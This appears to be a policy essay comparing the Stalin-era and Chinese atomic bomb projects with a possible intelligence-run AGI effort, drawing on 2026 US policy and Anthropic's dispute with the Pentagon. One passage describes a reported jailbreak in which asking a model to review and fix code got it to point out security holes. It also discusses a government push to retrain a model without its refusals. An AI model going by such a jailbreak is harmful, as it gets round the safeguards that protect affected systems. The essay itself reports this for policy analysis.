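# How an intelligence-run AGI project would differ from the Soviet and Chinese bomb projects

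## Who ran the Soviet and Chinese bomb projects, and what an intelligence-run AGI effort would be

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and China tested its first on 16 October 1964. In both countries a small secret committee of senior officials ran the work and answered to the party leader. Stalin appointed Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, to chair the Soviet committee. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired China's committee, formed in 1962.

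People often group the Soviet and Chinese bomb projects together as security-run projects. In a security-run weapons project, a coercive apparatus, or a secret committee that commands one, directs the money, labour, sites and staff. The coercive apparatus is the state bodies that watch, arrest and use force: secret police, intelligence services, ordinary police and, at times, the army.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Private companies lead its development, but governments have built closer ties with them, and since October 2026 the US director of national intelligence has chaired the president's task force on AI. An intelligence-run AGI effort would go much further, with an intelligence service deciding what to build, who works on it and who may use it.

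The bomb projects are the natural precedents for an intelligence-run AGI project, because in both of them a one-party state built the most important weapon of its day in secret and in a hurry. How much they can teach depends on which differences keep their lessons from carrying over. Several differences concern the inputs, such as who owns the plant, whether the experts can leave, and how scarce the hardware is. Another is how the people in charge can tell whether the product works. The largest is what the product can do. AGI could read a nation's letters and sort its informers' reports, which a bomb cannot do, so it could take over a large part of the coercive apparatus's own job.

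### Stalin's Special Committee

Stalin seems to have chosen Beria at once. The Nuclear Museum's *Lavrentiy P. Beria* dates the appointment to 7 August 1945, the day after the United States bombed Hiroshima. Beria received formal powers on 20 August, in a top-secret edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), the small war cabinet that Stalin chaired. With it, Stalin created a Special Committee of nine men to supervise all work on the atomic energy of uranium, from geological surveys and laboratory research to producing a bomb. The committee's remit included uranium deposits abroad, in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and elsewhere.

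Beria chaired the committee, whose members came from the police, the party, industry and science. Two were from his circle: Avraamii Zavenyagin, his deputy at the NKVD (the interior commissariat, which ran the police, the internal troops and the prison camps), and Vasilii Makhnev, who handled the committee's paperwork. Georgii Malenkov represented the party leadership. Three members controlled factories and supplies. Nikolai Voznesenskii ran the state planning agency, Gosplan, Boris Vannikov the munitions industry and Mikhail Pervukhin the chemical industry. The other two members were the physicists Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, and Pyotr Kapitsa.

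Stalin placed two bodies below the committee. A Technical Council of eleven members, eight of them scientists, examined research plans and plant designs before they went to the committee. The First Main Directorate, a new government department under Vannikov, supervised the institutes and factories day to day, with Zavenyagin as first deputy. Scientists therefore had a strong influence on technical questions but little say in anything else.

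The edict was unusual in the financial and legal protection Stalin gave the project, which hid it from almost everyone in a state that relied on inspectors and planning targets. The committee had its own staff and its own account at the State Bank. It decided how much money, how many workers and what materials the First Main Directorate needed, and Gosplan had to find them and book them under a vague heading, "Special Expenditures of the GKO" (the war cabinet's Russian initials). The Directorate's institutes and plants did not have to register their staff with the finance authorities. No organisation or person could interfere in the Directorate's work, or even ask for information about it, without special permission from the war cabinet.

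Beria had enormous power over the project, but Stalin could take it away. The committee had to go to Stalin when it needed a government decision. According to Zhores Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Stalin personally signed all final decisions, including some that looked trivial, because his signature made the other ministries cooperate.

Stalin put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence work on the uranium industry and atomic bombs, including that of the state security commissariat and military intelligence. Beria therefore ran the bomb committee, decided what the spies looked for, and received what they found.

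Beria gave up the post of interior commissar around the turn of 1946 and stayed on as a deputy head of government, so the usual shorthand that the secret police chief built the Soviet bomb is slightly inaccurate. For most of the project, he drew on the interior ministry (renamed the MVD that spring) through the committee rather than as the ministry's head. This seems to have made little practical difference, as the ministry went on supplying whatever the committee asked for.

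### What the NKVD supplied

Oleg Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* attributes the security organs' large role in the Soviet bomb project to the project's priority, the demand for absolute secrecy, the ability of managers with a security background to get things done, and the NKVD's own money, materials and camp labour. The camp labour is the best documented of these factors, and uranium mining shows what difference it made.

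The commissariat for non-ferrous metals had begun mining uranium in Central Asia after a November 1942 decision, but made almost no progress. According to Medvedev, it could not find volunteers for the mines. A July 1943 plan called for 450 students to dig during their holidays. Donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths, 75 to 100 kilograms at a time. At the end of 1944, the whole Soviet uranium industry employed about 500 people, while Kurchatov was asking for 200 tonnes of pure metal.

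On 8 December 1944, eight months before the Special Committee existed and before there was a full bomb project, Stalin moved all uranium mining and processing to the NKVD, the Soviet secret police. By February 1945 the NKVD had decided to send in Crimean Tatars, whom it had deported from their homeland the year before, and convicts from other camps who had worked as miners, geologists, chemists or mechanics. In August, 2,295 prisoners were working at the new Combine No. 6. The combine had processed about 10,000 tonnes of ore by the end of that year, and it processed more than 600,000 tonnes in 1950.

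The NKVD had an advantage in mining ore because it could order people to a desert and they could not refuse. The mining itself did not require a secret police.

The same held for construction, where the numbers were larger. Medvedev gives prisoner counts for the main sites:

| Site | Work | Date | Prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine No. 6, Central Asia | Uranium mines and mills | 1950 | 7,210 (of 18,000 workers) |
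| Chelyabinsk-40, Urals | Plutonium production | End of 1947 | 20,376 |
| Arzamas-16, central Russia | Bomb design and assembly | End of 1947 | More than 10,000 |
| Sverdlovsk-44, Urals | Separation of uranium isotopes | 1950–51 | More than 18,000 |
| Coastal Camp, Far East | Uranium, but also nickel, cobalt, coal and gold | 1951 | More than 30,000 |

The first four rows add up to roughly 56,000 people, though the figures are for different years. They leave out several groups who were hardly freer. Construction soldiers worked beside the convicts, and many of them were former prisoners of war whom the state distrusted because the Germans had held them. At Chelyabinsk-40, soldiers, prisoners and other builders together reached 45,000 in 1948. Deported Tatars and Moldavians worked in the Central Asian mines but were not counted as prisoners. Medvedev puts the number of German prisoners of war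 in the uranium mines of East Germany and Czechoslovakia at nearly 50,000 in 1948. The interior ministry controlled and guarded those mines until 1952.

Estimates of the number of prisoners who worked on the whole project vary widely. Medvedev's earlier Moscow Times article, *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, refers to "millions of prisoners". It also quotes a CIA description of Chelyabinsk-40 in 1956 with about 60,000 convicts and 25,000 men from General Vlasov's army, which had fought on the German side. That is several times the 1947 figure he later gave for the same site. Kirkus Reviews' summary of historian David Holloway's book on Stalin and the bomb gives "hundreds of thousands" in the uranium mines and elsewhere.

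"Millions" is very hard to believe. Soviet camps, colonies and prisons held about 2.76 million people in total at the start of 1950, and most of them were cutting timber, laying track or mining things other than uranium. Hundreds of thousands is plausible over a decade, allowing for turnover, soldiers, deportees and the mines abroad. The main Soviet sites probably held tens of thousands of prisoners at any one time. The numbers will stay uncertain for some time, partly because the camps were secret and partly because nobody kept some of the records. For instance, prisoners at Chelyabinsk-40 had no radiation dosimeters, so there are no figures for what the work did to them.

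This kind of labour made it possible to do work that free workers with a trade union would presumably have refused. In January 1949 corrosion forced the first plutonium reactor to shut down. The safe course was to drop the uranium blocks into the water basin below, but that would have damaged many of them, and there was not enough fresh uranium for a second load. Beria, Vannikov, Zavenyagin and Kurchatov chose instead to lift out about 39,000 highly radioactive blocks, sort them by hand and reuse the sound ones. The work took 39 days and involved all the men on the site, including thousands of prisoners and Kurchatov himself, whose health never recovered.

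The NKVD also supplied the guards and the closed towns, where people who had gained the right to leave were treated cruelly to protect secrecy. When an amnesty freed more than 2,000 prisoners at Arzamas-16 in 1948, the managers expected most of them to stay on as civilian workers. But many wanted to leave, and they knew where the bomb laboratory was. In December the ministry ordered 2,000 released prisoners from the site to a special camp in the Magadan region, on the Pacific side of the country. For the same reason, Combine No. 6 kept its Moldavians after they had gained the right to go home.

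The police also ran some laboratories. Bukharin notes that the institute that developed plutonium processing was part of the NKVD from its founding in 1944 until October 1945. According to the CIA, the institutes where captured German scientists worked were under the interior ministry until 1950.

Finally, the Soviet project had stolen designs. Beria's double role gave him reports from spies inside the American project, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Russia's foreign intelligence service released a set of wartime documents in 1992, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) stresses how much detail they contain. Medvedev, in his earlier article, calls the first Soviet reactor and bomb almost exact copies of American ones. Espionage saved the physicists from trying the wrong bomb, but they still needed plutonium, which required mines, reactors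 and chemical plants on an industrial scale.

Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, thought that Beria personified evil but also called him "a first class manager able to bring every job to its conclusion." His testimony carries some weight, since he had no reason to flatter Beria by the time he could speak freely. It suggests that force alone does not explain the Soviet success. Beria's camps supplied the labor, but the committee could also make a dozen ministries deliver on time. A competent civilian with Stalin's backing might have been able to make the ministries deliver too.

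### China's Central Special Committee

The Chinese project is a partial test of that idea. *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Lewis and Xue Litai, is the standard account in English, and the organisation it describes looks rather different from Beria's.

Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided to build a bomb in January 1955, at first with Soviet help. A civilian-sounding body, called the Second Ministry of Machine Building from 1958, ran the mines, the plants and the weapons institute. From the same year, Marshal Nie Rongzhen, a veteran army commander, oversaw weapons research as head of the defence science commission. Moscow withdrew its help in 1959 and 1960, while the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward was draining state funds. In 1961 the leadership argued over whether the country could afford to continue. Nie and others insisted that it could, and their view prevailed.

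By 1962 the problem was coordination. The bomb needed special steels, instruments, chemicals and railway wagons from ministries with other priorities, and the Second Ministry, which ranked no higher, could not give them orders. That autumn it set a goal of conducting a test within about two years. Luo Ruiqing, the army's chief of staff, proposed a committee with the authority to make everyone else help. Mao approved it in early November, with a note telling all concerned to cooperate energetically, and the Central Special Committee first met on 17 November.

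Zhou Enlai chaired the fifteen-member committee. The other members were seven vice-premiers, including Nie and Luo, and seven officials of ministerial rank from the defence industries and the army. The committee assigned tasks to ministries, moved specialists between institutes and settled disputes over materials. Nie represented the research side, and Luo ran the committee's office, which followed up on its decisions.

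Luo joined the bomb project as chief of staff and head of the office that managed the defence industries. He had been China's first minister of public security, from 1949 to 1959, and had built up the national police, which is why someone might call this a police project. But he had left that job three years before he joined, and Xie Fuzhi, the police minister in 1962, had no seat on the committee.

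China's police did not own any large part of the work either. The Second Ministry had the mines and plants, and army engineering troops built the test site at Lop Nur in the western desert. During the Great Leap Forward, peasants dug some of the early uranium ore with hand tools as part of a party mass campaign. Security officers vetted the staff and guarded the secrets, and China had labour camps, some of them in the same province as the weapons institute. But no interior ministry served as the bomb's main builder, mine owner and intelligence chief all at once.

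So China's project was security-run only in the weaker sense that a secret committee with power to command the army and the police directed it. The committee's authority came from the party and the army, through the premier's office, rather than from a secret police apparatus. Of the two bomb projects, then, only the Soviet one can be cited as evidence that police control works. The Chinese project is better evidence for the more modest claim that a small committee with the leader's backing can force ministries to cooperate.

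Both projects continued after their security officials fell from power. Stalin's successors arrested Beria in June 1953 and shot him that December, but the first Soviet thermonuclear test still went ahead in August. Mao purged Luo at the end of 1965, and China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

### Four degrees of control over AI

"Intelligence control of AI" can mean four very different degrees of control, and much of the argument about it goes wrong because people shift from one to another.

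1. Testing. The service measures what a model can do and reports the result to someone. It gains knowledge. The developer still decides what to train and whom to sell it to.
2. Access. The service's own staff use the model in their work. How secure that access is depends on who holds the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Whoever has the file and enough chips can run the model without asking anyone; a customer who reaches the model through the company's servers can lose it overnight.
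3. Direction. The service decides what developers build: which abilities to train for, which safeguards to include or leave out, perhaps who gets the result. A private company may still own the computers and pay the salaries.
4. Command. The service controls the money, the staff and the sites as well, as Beria's committee did.

Only command fully meets the definition of an intelligence-run AGI effort, because only under command does the intelligence service choose who works on the project. Direction comes close, and the difference would matter little if the researchers had nowhere else to work. Testing and access fall well short, however thorough they are.

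On this scale the NKVD had command of Soviet uranium mining from December 1944. China's police ministry never had even direction of the bomb.

The degrees do not have to arrive in order. A service can use a model that it has never tested, or train its own without directing anyone else's. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* does lay out a likely sequence for the United States. It begins with visibility (reporting and evaluations), moves to conditional permission for some training runs and releases, then to classified development and government priority over hardware, with outright nationalisation only after a crisis. This is one analyst's forecast, and it concerns the state as a whole. A commerce department could direct AI companies as firmly as a spy agency could, but the comparison with Beria depends heavily on which of them does it.

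### Where the US arrangements of 2026 fall

The arrangements that the United States made in 2026 provide for testing and access. A few provisions could grow into something more, but none of the arrangements is an intelligence-run AGI effort.

The testing role comes from an executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and in particular their skill at hacking. Trump told several departments to develop classified benchmarks for that skill. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and defends government networks, then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing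 them to other trusted partners, and may work with it to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it should not be read as creating a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of a think tank called the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that a company that declines the voluntary programme can still be given the label. The NSA applies the label using a secret test that the company can neither see nor contest. Koopman is right about the procedure, but how much it matters depends on what follows from the label, and the order attaches nothing compulsory to it. Any pressure will be informal. The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access whatever the order provides.

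The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, also evaluates models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House has told developers that the NSA's programme will exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The Defense One article also found no confirmation that the programme was fully running or that any company had handed over a model through it.

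The intelligence agencies have gone furthest in gaining access to AI models. Three days after the order, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay", to buy from several suppliers, and to rewrite their procurement rules within 120 days so that the public no longer has better models than the agencies do. It also forbids them to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and holds agency heads responsible for compliance.

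Later in the year the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference near Washington, "We want access to all the models." He did not say what kind of access. Defense One lists the possibilities: use through a company-controlled service, a version inside a government system, or access for testing the security of classified networks. The company could cut the agency off under the first arrangement but might not be able to under the second. The agency was by then trying out Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Parts of the agency had temporarily lost access to the newer Mythos 5 because of an export-control dispute between the company and the administration, which would not happen to an agency that ran the project itself.

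Trump's memorandum addresses that problem by requiring the security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system the agencies depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use shows why officials wanted this. The rule would make it much harder for a company to withdraw access, and it shifts power over the finished model from the company to the government, but it does not let the government decide what the company trains next.

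On paper, the Super Intelligence Force most resembles the Soviet arrangement of 1945, because an intelligence chief chairs a small committee that answers to the leader, as Beria did. Trump announced the AI task force, named after his preferred term for AI, on 4 October and made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, its chair. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

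The task force has far less power than Beria's committee had. It adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At that meeting, its members agreed to commission a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. They have warned companies that late notice of incidents "will not be tolerated", and the Pentagon's member is to build a system for reporting incidents. They plan to rely on existing laws for enforcement (Gold 2026, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*). The Soviet committee could set the size of its own workforce and have the planning agency pay for it, whereas Clayton's group has no laboratories or computing centres and no authority to hire or assign AI researchers at private companies.

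It had not reported by early December, and the 120 days run until about 12 February 2027. Clayton said on 20 October that recommendations would come soon but declined to commit to a date, according to 杨, in *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*, on a Chinese financial news site. A recommendation for compulsory testing would strengthen the lowest degree of control, but giving an intelligence agency a say over training runs would be a much bigger change, because it would be a move to direction.

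There have already been hints of state direction. In the summer the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because of a reported way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review's analyst thinks the NSA was probably among the agencies involved, but also describes officials, cloud companies and the developer improvising. For a while the state decided who could use a frontier model, but it did so by restricting a finished product, and it has since lifted the controls that had cut off the NSA.

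A provision of the June memorandum that has drawn less attention comes closest to putting security agencies in command of AI development. It lets them develop AI internally when commercial products don't meet their security or mission needs, and it gave officials 90 days to plan how to provide enough computing power, including high-security centres of the agencies' own. An intelligence service that trained a frontier model in such a centre, with its own staff, would have every element of an intelligence-run effort. No US agency has announced such an effort. An agency would first have to find the researchers and chips, and private companies currently have most of both.

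## State-owned bomb plants and commercial AI companies

The Soviet and Chinese states paid for their bombs, built them and were the only customers. The bombs earned no revenue, so either project would have ended if its leader had lost interest, but neither had to satisfy anyone else.

Stalin moved uranium mining to the NKVD, the secret police, in December 1944. The state lost no income by doing this, because the mines had no shareholders who could sell and no customers who could go to a competitor. Even in the United States, where private firms such as DuPont built and ran the wartime bomb plants, the government was the only buyer.

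Frontier AI developers are businesses, and more than a billion people use AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the three months to the end of September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that puts revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.24 billion, about thirteen times the figure for the same months of 2025.

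Anthropic still spends slightly more than it earns. Its operating expenses for the third quarter were $17.5 billion, and it blames the resulting loss of $567 million mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs more than multi-year contracts. Nolan also reports that the company has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. At the third quarter's pace, it would need 13 years to take in that much revenue, so it is counting on much more growth. Investors seem to expect that growth too. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the opening price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

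The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of US output at its peak. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the same share of today's economy at about $122 billion a year. Anthropic's commitments total more than seven times that amount, although it will spread the payments over several years.

The US government spends a little over $100 billion a year on all its intelligence agencies, and Anthropic's expenses are running at about $70 billion a year. An intelligence service that took over the company and closed it to the public would lose the revenue that covers those expenses. The expenses would also fall, since many of the company's chips are used to serve customers, but the service would still need far more money than any spy agency normally gets.

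### How coercion could run the business backwards

A government that seized a frontier AI company would get its chips and model weights, but the company might not stay at the frontier for long. The writer jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, made this argument in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic broke out in February 2026.

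jhallard describes three loops as flywheels because each turn makes the next one easier. In the first, people choose the products with the best models, and their use yields data for training the next model, such as which answers they preferred and where the model failed. In the second, use brings in revenue, which raises the company's valuation and helps it raise money to buy more chips and pay researchers more. The third runs inside the company, where most of the daily work is writing software, so a better coding model helps engineers finish its successor sooner. Staff at xAI, a rival developer, were reportedly using Claude to write code until Anthropic cut off their access.

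By contrast, a government can redirect a steel mill's output without making the mill worse at producing steel. The legal tools that the US government uses to pressure industry date from an era dominated by heavy industries such as steel.

In the essay's imagined case, the government pressures Anthropic in three steps. It first demands and gets an existing model without the contract's restrictions, but within a quarter that model has fallen behind the best commercial ones. It then demands the newest model, which refuses some of the work, such as sorting intercepted messages that might belong to Americans. Officials cannot simply switch the refusals off, because Anthropic trained them into the weights. Finally, the government compels the company to train a version without the refusals.

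From here the feedback loops reverse. Staff work shorter hours and put more in writing to protect themselves, and a few senior researchers leave. Investors see that the state can requisition the company's most valuable property, so they pay less for its shares. The company has already promised to buy huge amounts of computing power, assuming it could keep raising money, and now it may not be able to pay. Its collapse would hurt the cloud companies that are counting on those payments, so the government guarantees the debts and takes board seats in return. Classified work requires security clearances, which divide the staff. Development slows, and customers leave, taking their data and revenue with them. The state ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind a competitor, possibly one abroad.

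By jhallard's own account, this is a thought experiment with invented details, and it depends on some large assumptions. One is that no frontier company is willing at the start to do what the government wants. If one were, jhallard concedes, "the game collapses", because the government could give its business to that company and leave the rest alone. Another is that companies will go on depending on researchers who can leave. As AI automates more of the research, power inside the companies shifts to a few executives, whom governments know how to handle. jhallard suggests that a patient state might therefore get control without breaking anything.

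Another assumption, that the state needs frontier models, matters more for an intelligence service than for an army. A service that wants to break into a rival power's networks does need them, because even a small lead matters a lot there. But a secret police that wanted to sort its own citizens' letters would be competing with those citizens, and a model a year behind the frontier might be good enough. The threat of falling behind would deter such a service much less.

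### What a government would gain by pooling the companies' chips

The state might also take over all the companies at once, leaving customers and staff no domestic competitor to go to. Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how much compute this would give the state. They assumed that the US government would start a project that consolidates private AI resources and spends about as large a share of national output as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak.

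They concluded that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in the early 2020s, and about 500 times the largest training run as of mid-2025.

Berg and Ho reached the figure in two ways. They began with a budget at Apollo's peak share of output, 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year, for three years. Four-fifths of it buys hardware. The chips start with the price and speed of Nvidia's H100, at 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar, and improve by 30% a year. The project runs them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their theoretical speed, using a less precise kind of arithmetic that doubles the speed:

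0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho then checked whether enough chips would exist. The AI hardware already in the United States was worth about $99 billion, and if Nvidia's sales stayed on trend, American buyers would add about $230 billion a year. Together, this hardware would equal 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. It would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could supply this by giving the project priority access to gas-fired plants already planned for 2027.

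They did not predict that any of this would happen, and they listed several possible obstacles. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project but could also cut off its supply of chips. Developers also do smaller test runs before a very large one, and these take time no matter how many chips are available. The estimate assumes ample money and political support and does not consider whether researchers would stay.

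On their figures, pooling the compute without extra spending would give the merged project four to five times as much as the largest single project had. The compute in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so this gain equals roughly one year of ordinary progress. A government can make it only once. Someone would still have to pay for the next generation of chips, and in the second calculation the money comes from companies that expect to earn it back from customers and investors. If the merger drove those customers and investors away, the government would have to supply the money itself, and the amount is more than twice what it spends on intelligence.

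Private spending has also grown so much since the estimate that the state now has less to add. Anthropic's commitments alone would cover more than three and a half years of the Apollo-sized budget. In 1945, Stalin was paying for an industry that would not otherwise have existed, whereas an American government that merged the AI companies would mostly be reorganizing one that private funders were already paying for. It would also have to avoid scaring those funders off.

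### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Whether private ownership stops a government from trying is a separate question, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence so far. Anthropic was already working closely with the security agencies. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026), the company's chief executive described it as the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations and other work.

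Anthropic's contracts excluded two uses: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Amodei supported lawful spying on foreigners, but warned that AI could combine records that agencies are already allowed to buy without a warrant into a picture of any American's life. He thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

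The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use". On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until Friday to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the government might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets it put its own orders ahead of a company's other business. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) thought the outcome would depend on exactly what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities helped both sides. As jhallard points out in an essay, the government's power to make a company produce something new, such as a model retrained to drop its refusals, is much less clear than its power to demand a product the company already sells.

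Hegseth's department also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Amodei said no government had ever done to an American company. On 26 February Amodei refused to comply and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

In the end the government excluded Anthropic rather than compelling it. Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using the company's technology. In March Hegseth applied the risk label under two laws and ordered military contractors not to do any business with Anthropic. The company sued over both designations, and the courts reached different conclusions.

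In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety and violated its right to free speech (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

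On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government supply chains. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, sets out the majority's reasons. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had argued over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation then under way abroad. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation. The majority left it to the president and the secretary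 to weigh that risk against the others. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The label therefore still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects the company's other business. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

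### The June order to cut off foreign users

The government had meanwhile found a quicker way to act, through export-control rules. On 12 June it used them to order Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

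The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. A user could get Fable to point out security holes by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the holes were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without any trick, and that no developer can make its safeguards perfect. It thought almost no new model could be released if the government held everyone to this standard. Anthropic complied despite its objections. It accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a fair and open procedure for doing so.

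Fortune (2026) cited media reports that researchers at Amazon had found the trick and taken it to the White House. Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. If the reports are right, one of Anthropic's biggest investors helped prompt the order, so shareholders may not always defend a company against the state.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had to promise to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company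 broke its promises or circumstances changed. OpenAI was under no such order, but it limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the process.

The promise about future models is probably the most important part. Officials did not direct Anthropic's work, but they had gained some initial influence over it by threatening its sales.

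### How much protection ownership gives

One can read these events as a success for private ownership. Anthropic refused a demand from the most powerful military in the world, and nine months later nobody had seized its chips or replaced its board. A Soviet factory director could not have refused to let Beria use the product in certain ways and then gone to court over it.

Investors also proved much less nervous than jhallard's scenario requires. In the essay, a public fight with the government and a few departures are enough to make them mark the company down. When jhallard wrote, frontier labs were trading at around 25 times their revenue. Anthropic opened in November, after the Pentagon's label and the June order, at about 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, though opening-day prices are a poor guide to lasting value and the government never forced the company to retrain its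 model, the most damaging step in the essay.

The other reading is that the state punished a company for saying no, and mostly got away with it. Anthropic claims that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It warned investors that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, as Nolan reports, and its prospectus lists nationalisation among its political risks. Anthropic could absorb the losses because it is very large and growing fast. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could wait for the courts. A smaller developer might well have signed within the week, and executives at other companies have seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

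Both readings are correct, partly because officials demanded different things in February and June. In February they wanted Anthropic to provide something, and it could decline. In June they wanted it to stop providing something, which required only that the company obey an order. Governments are much better at stopping a business than at making it build what they want. Running an AGI effort requires building, so private ownership protects a company better against a takeover than against a shutdown. But a state can use its power to stop a company to gain its cooperation, as it did when it restored Anthropic's access to its customers in return for promises about later models.

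Anthropic's ownership structure provides some of the protection. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by its seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Neither worried investors nor a government that bought shares on the open market could easily force Anthropic to settle. But this structure also leaves the government only a small number of people to pressure.

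But most of the protection probably comes from the courts, and private owners have much less of it where judges are not independent. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in public shortly before. Ant had investors, revenue and about a billion users, but it could not prevent the halt. The commercial nature of AI therefore distinguishes an American intelligence-run project from Beria's much more than it distinguishes a Chinese one.

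### Controlling only the last steps

All this assumes that a state would want to take over the companies, but it may need to control only the last, military steps of production. Governments let private firms make steel and engines and sell them to anyone, and take charge only when someone uses them to build a warship. Similarly, a state could let companies train general models for the public, then take a copy of one, remove its refusals, connect it to classified data or weapons, and run it on government machines.

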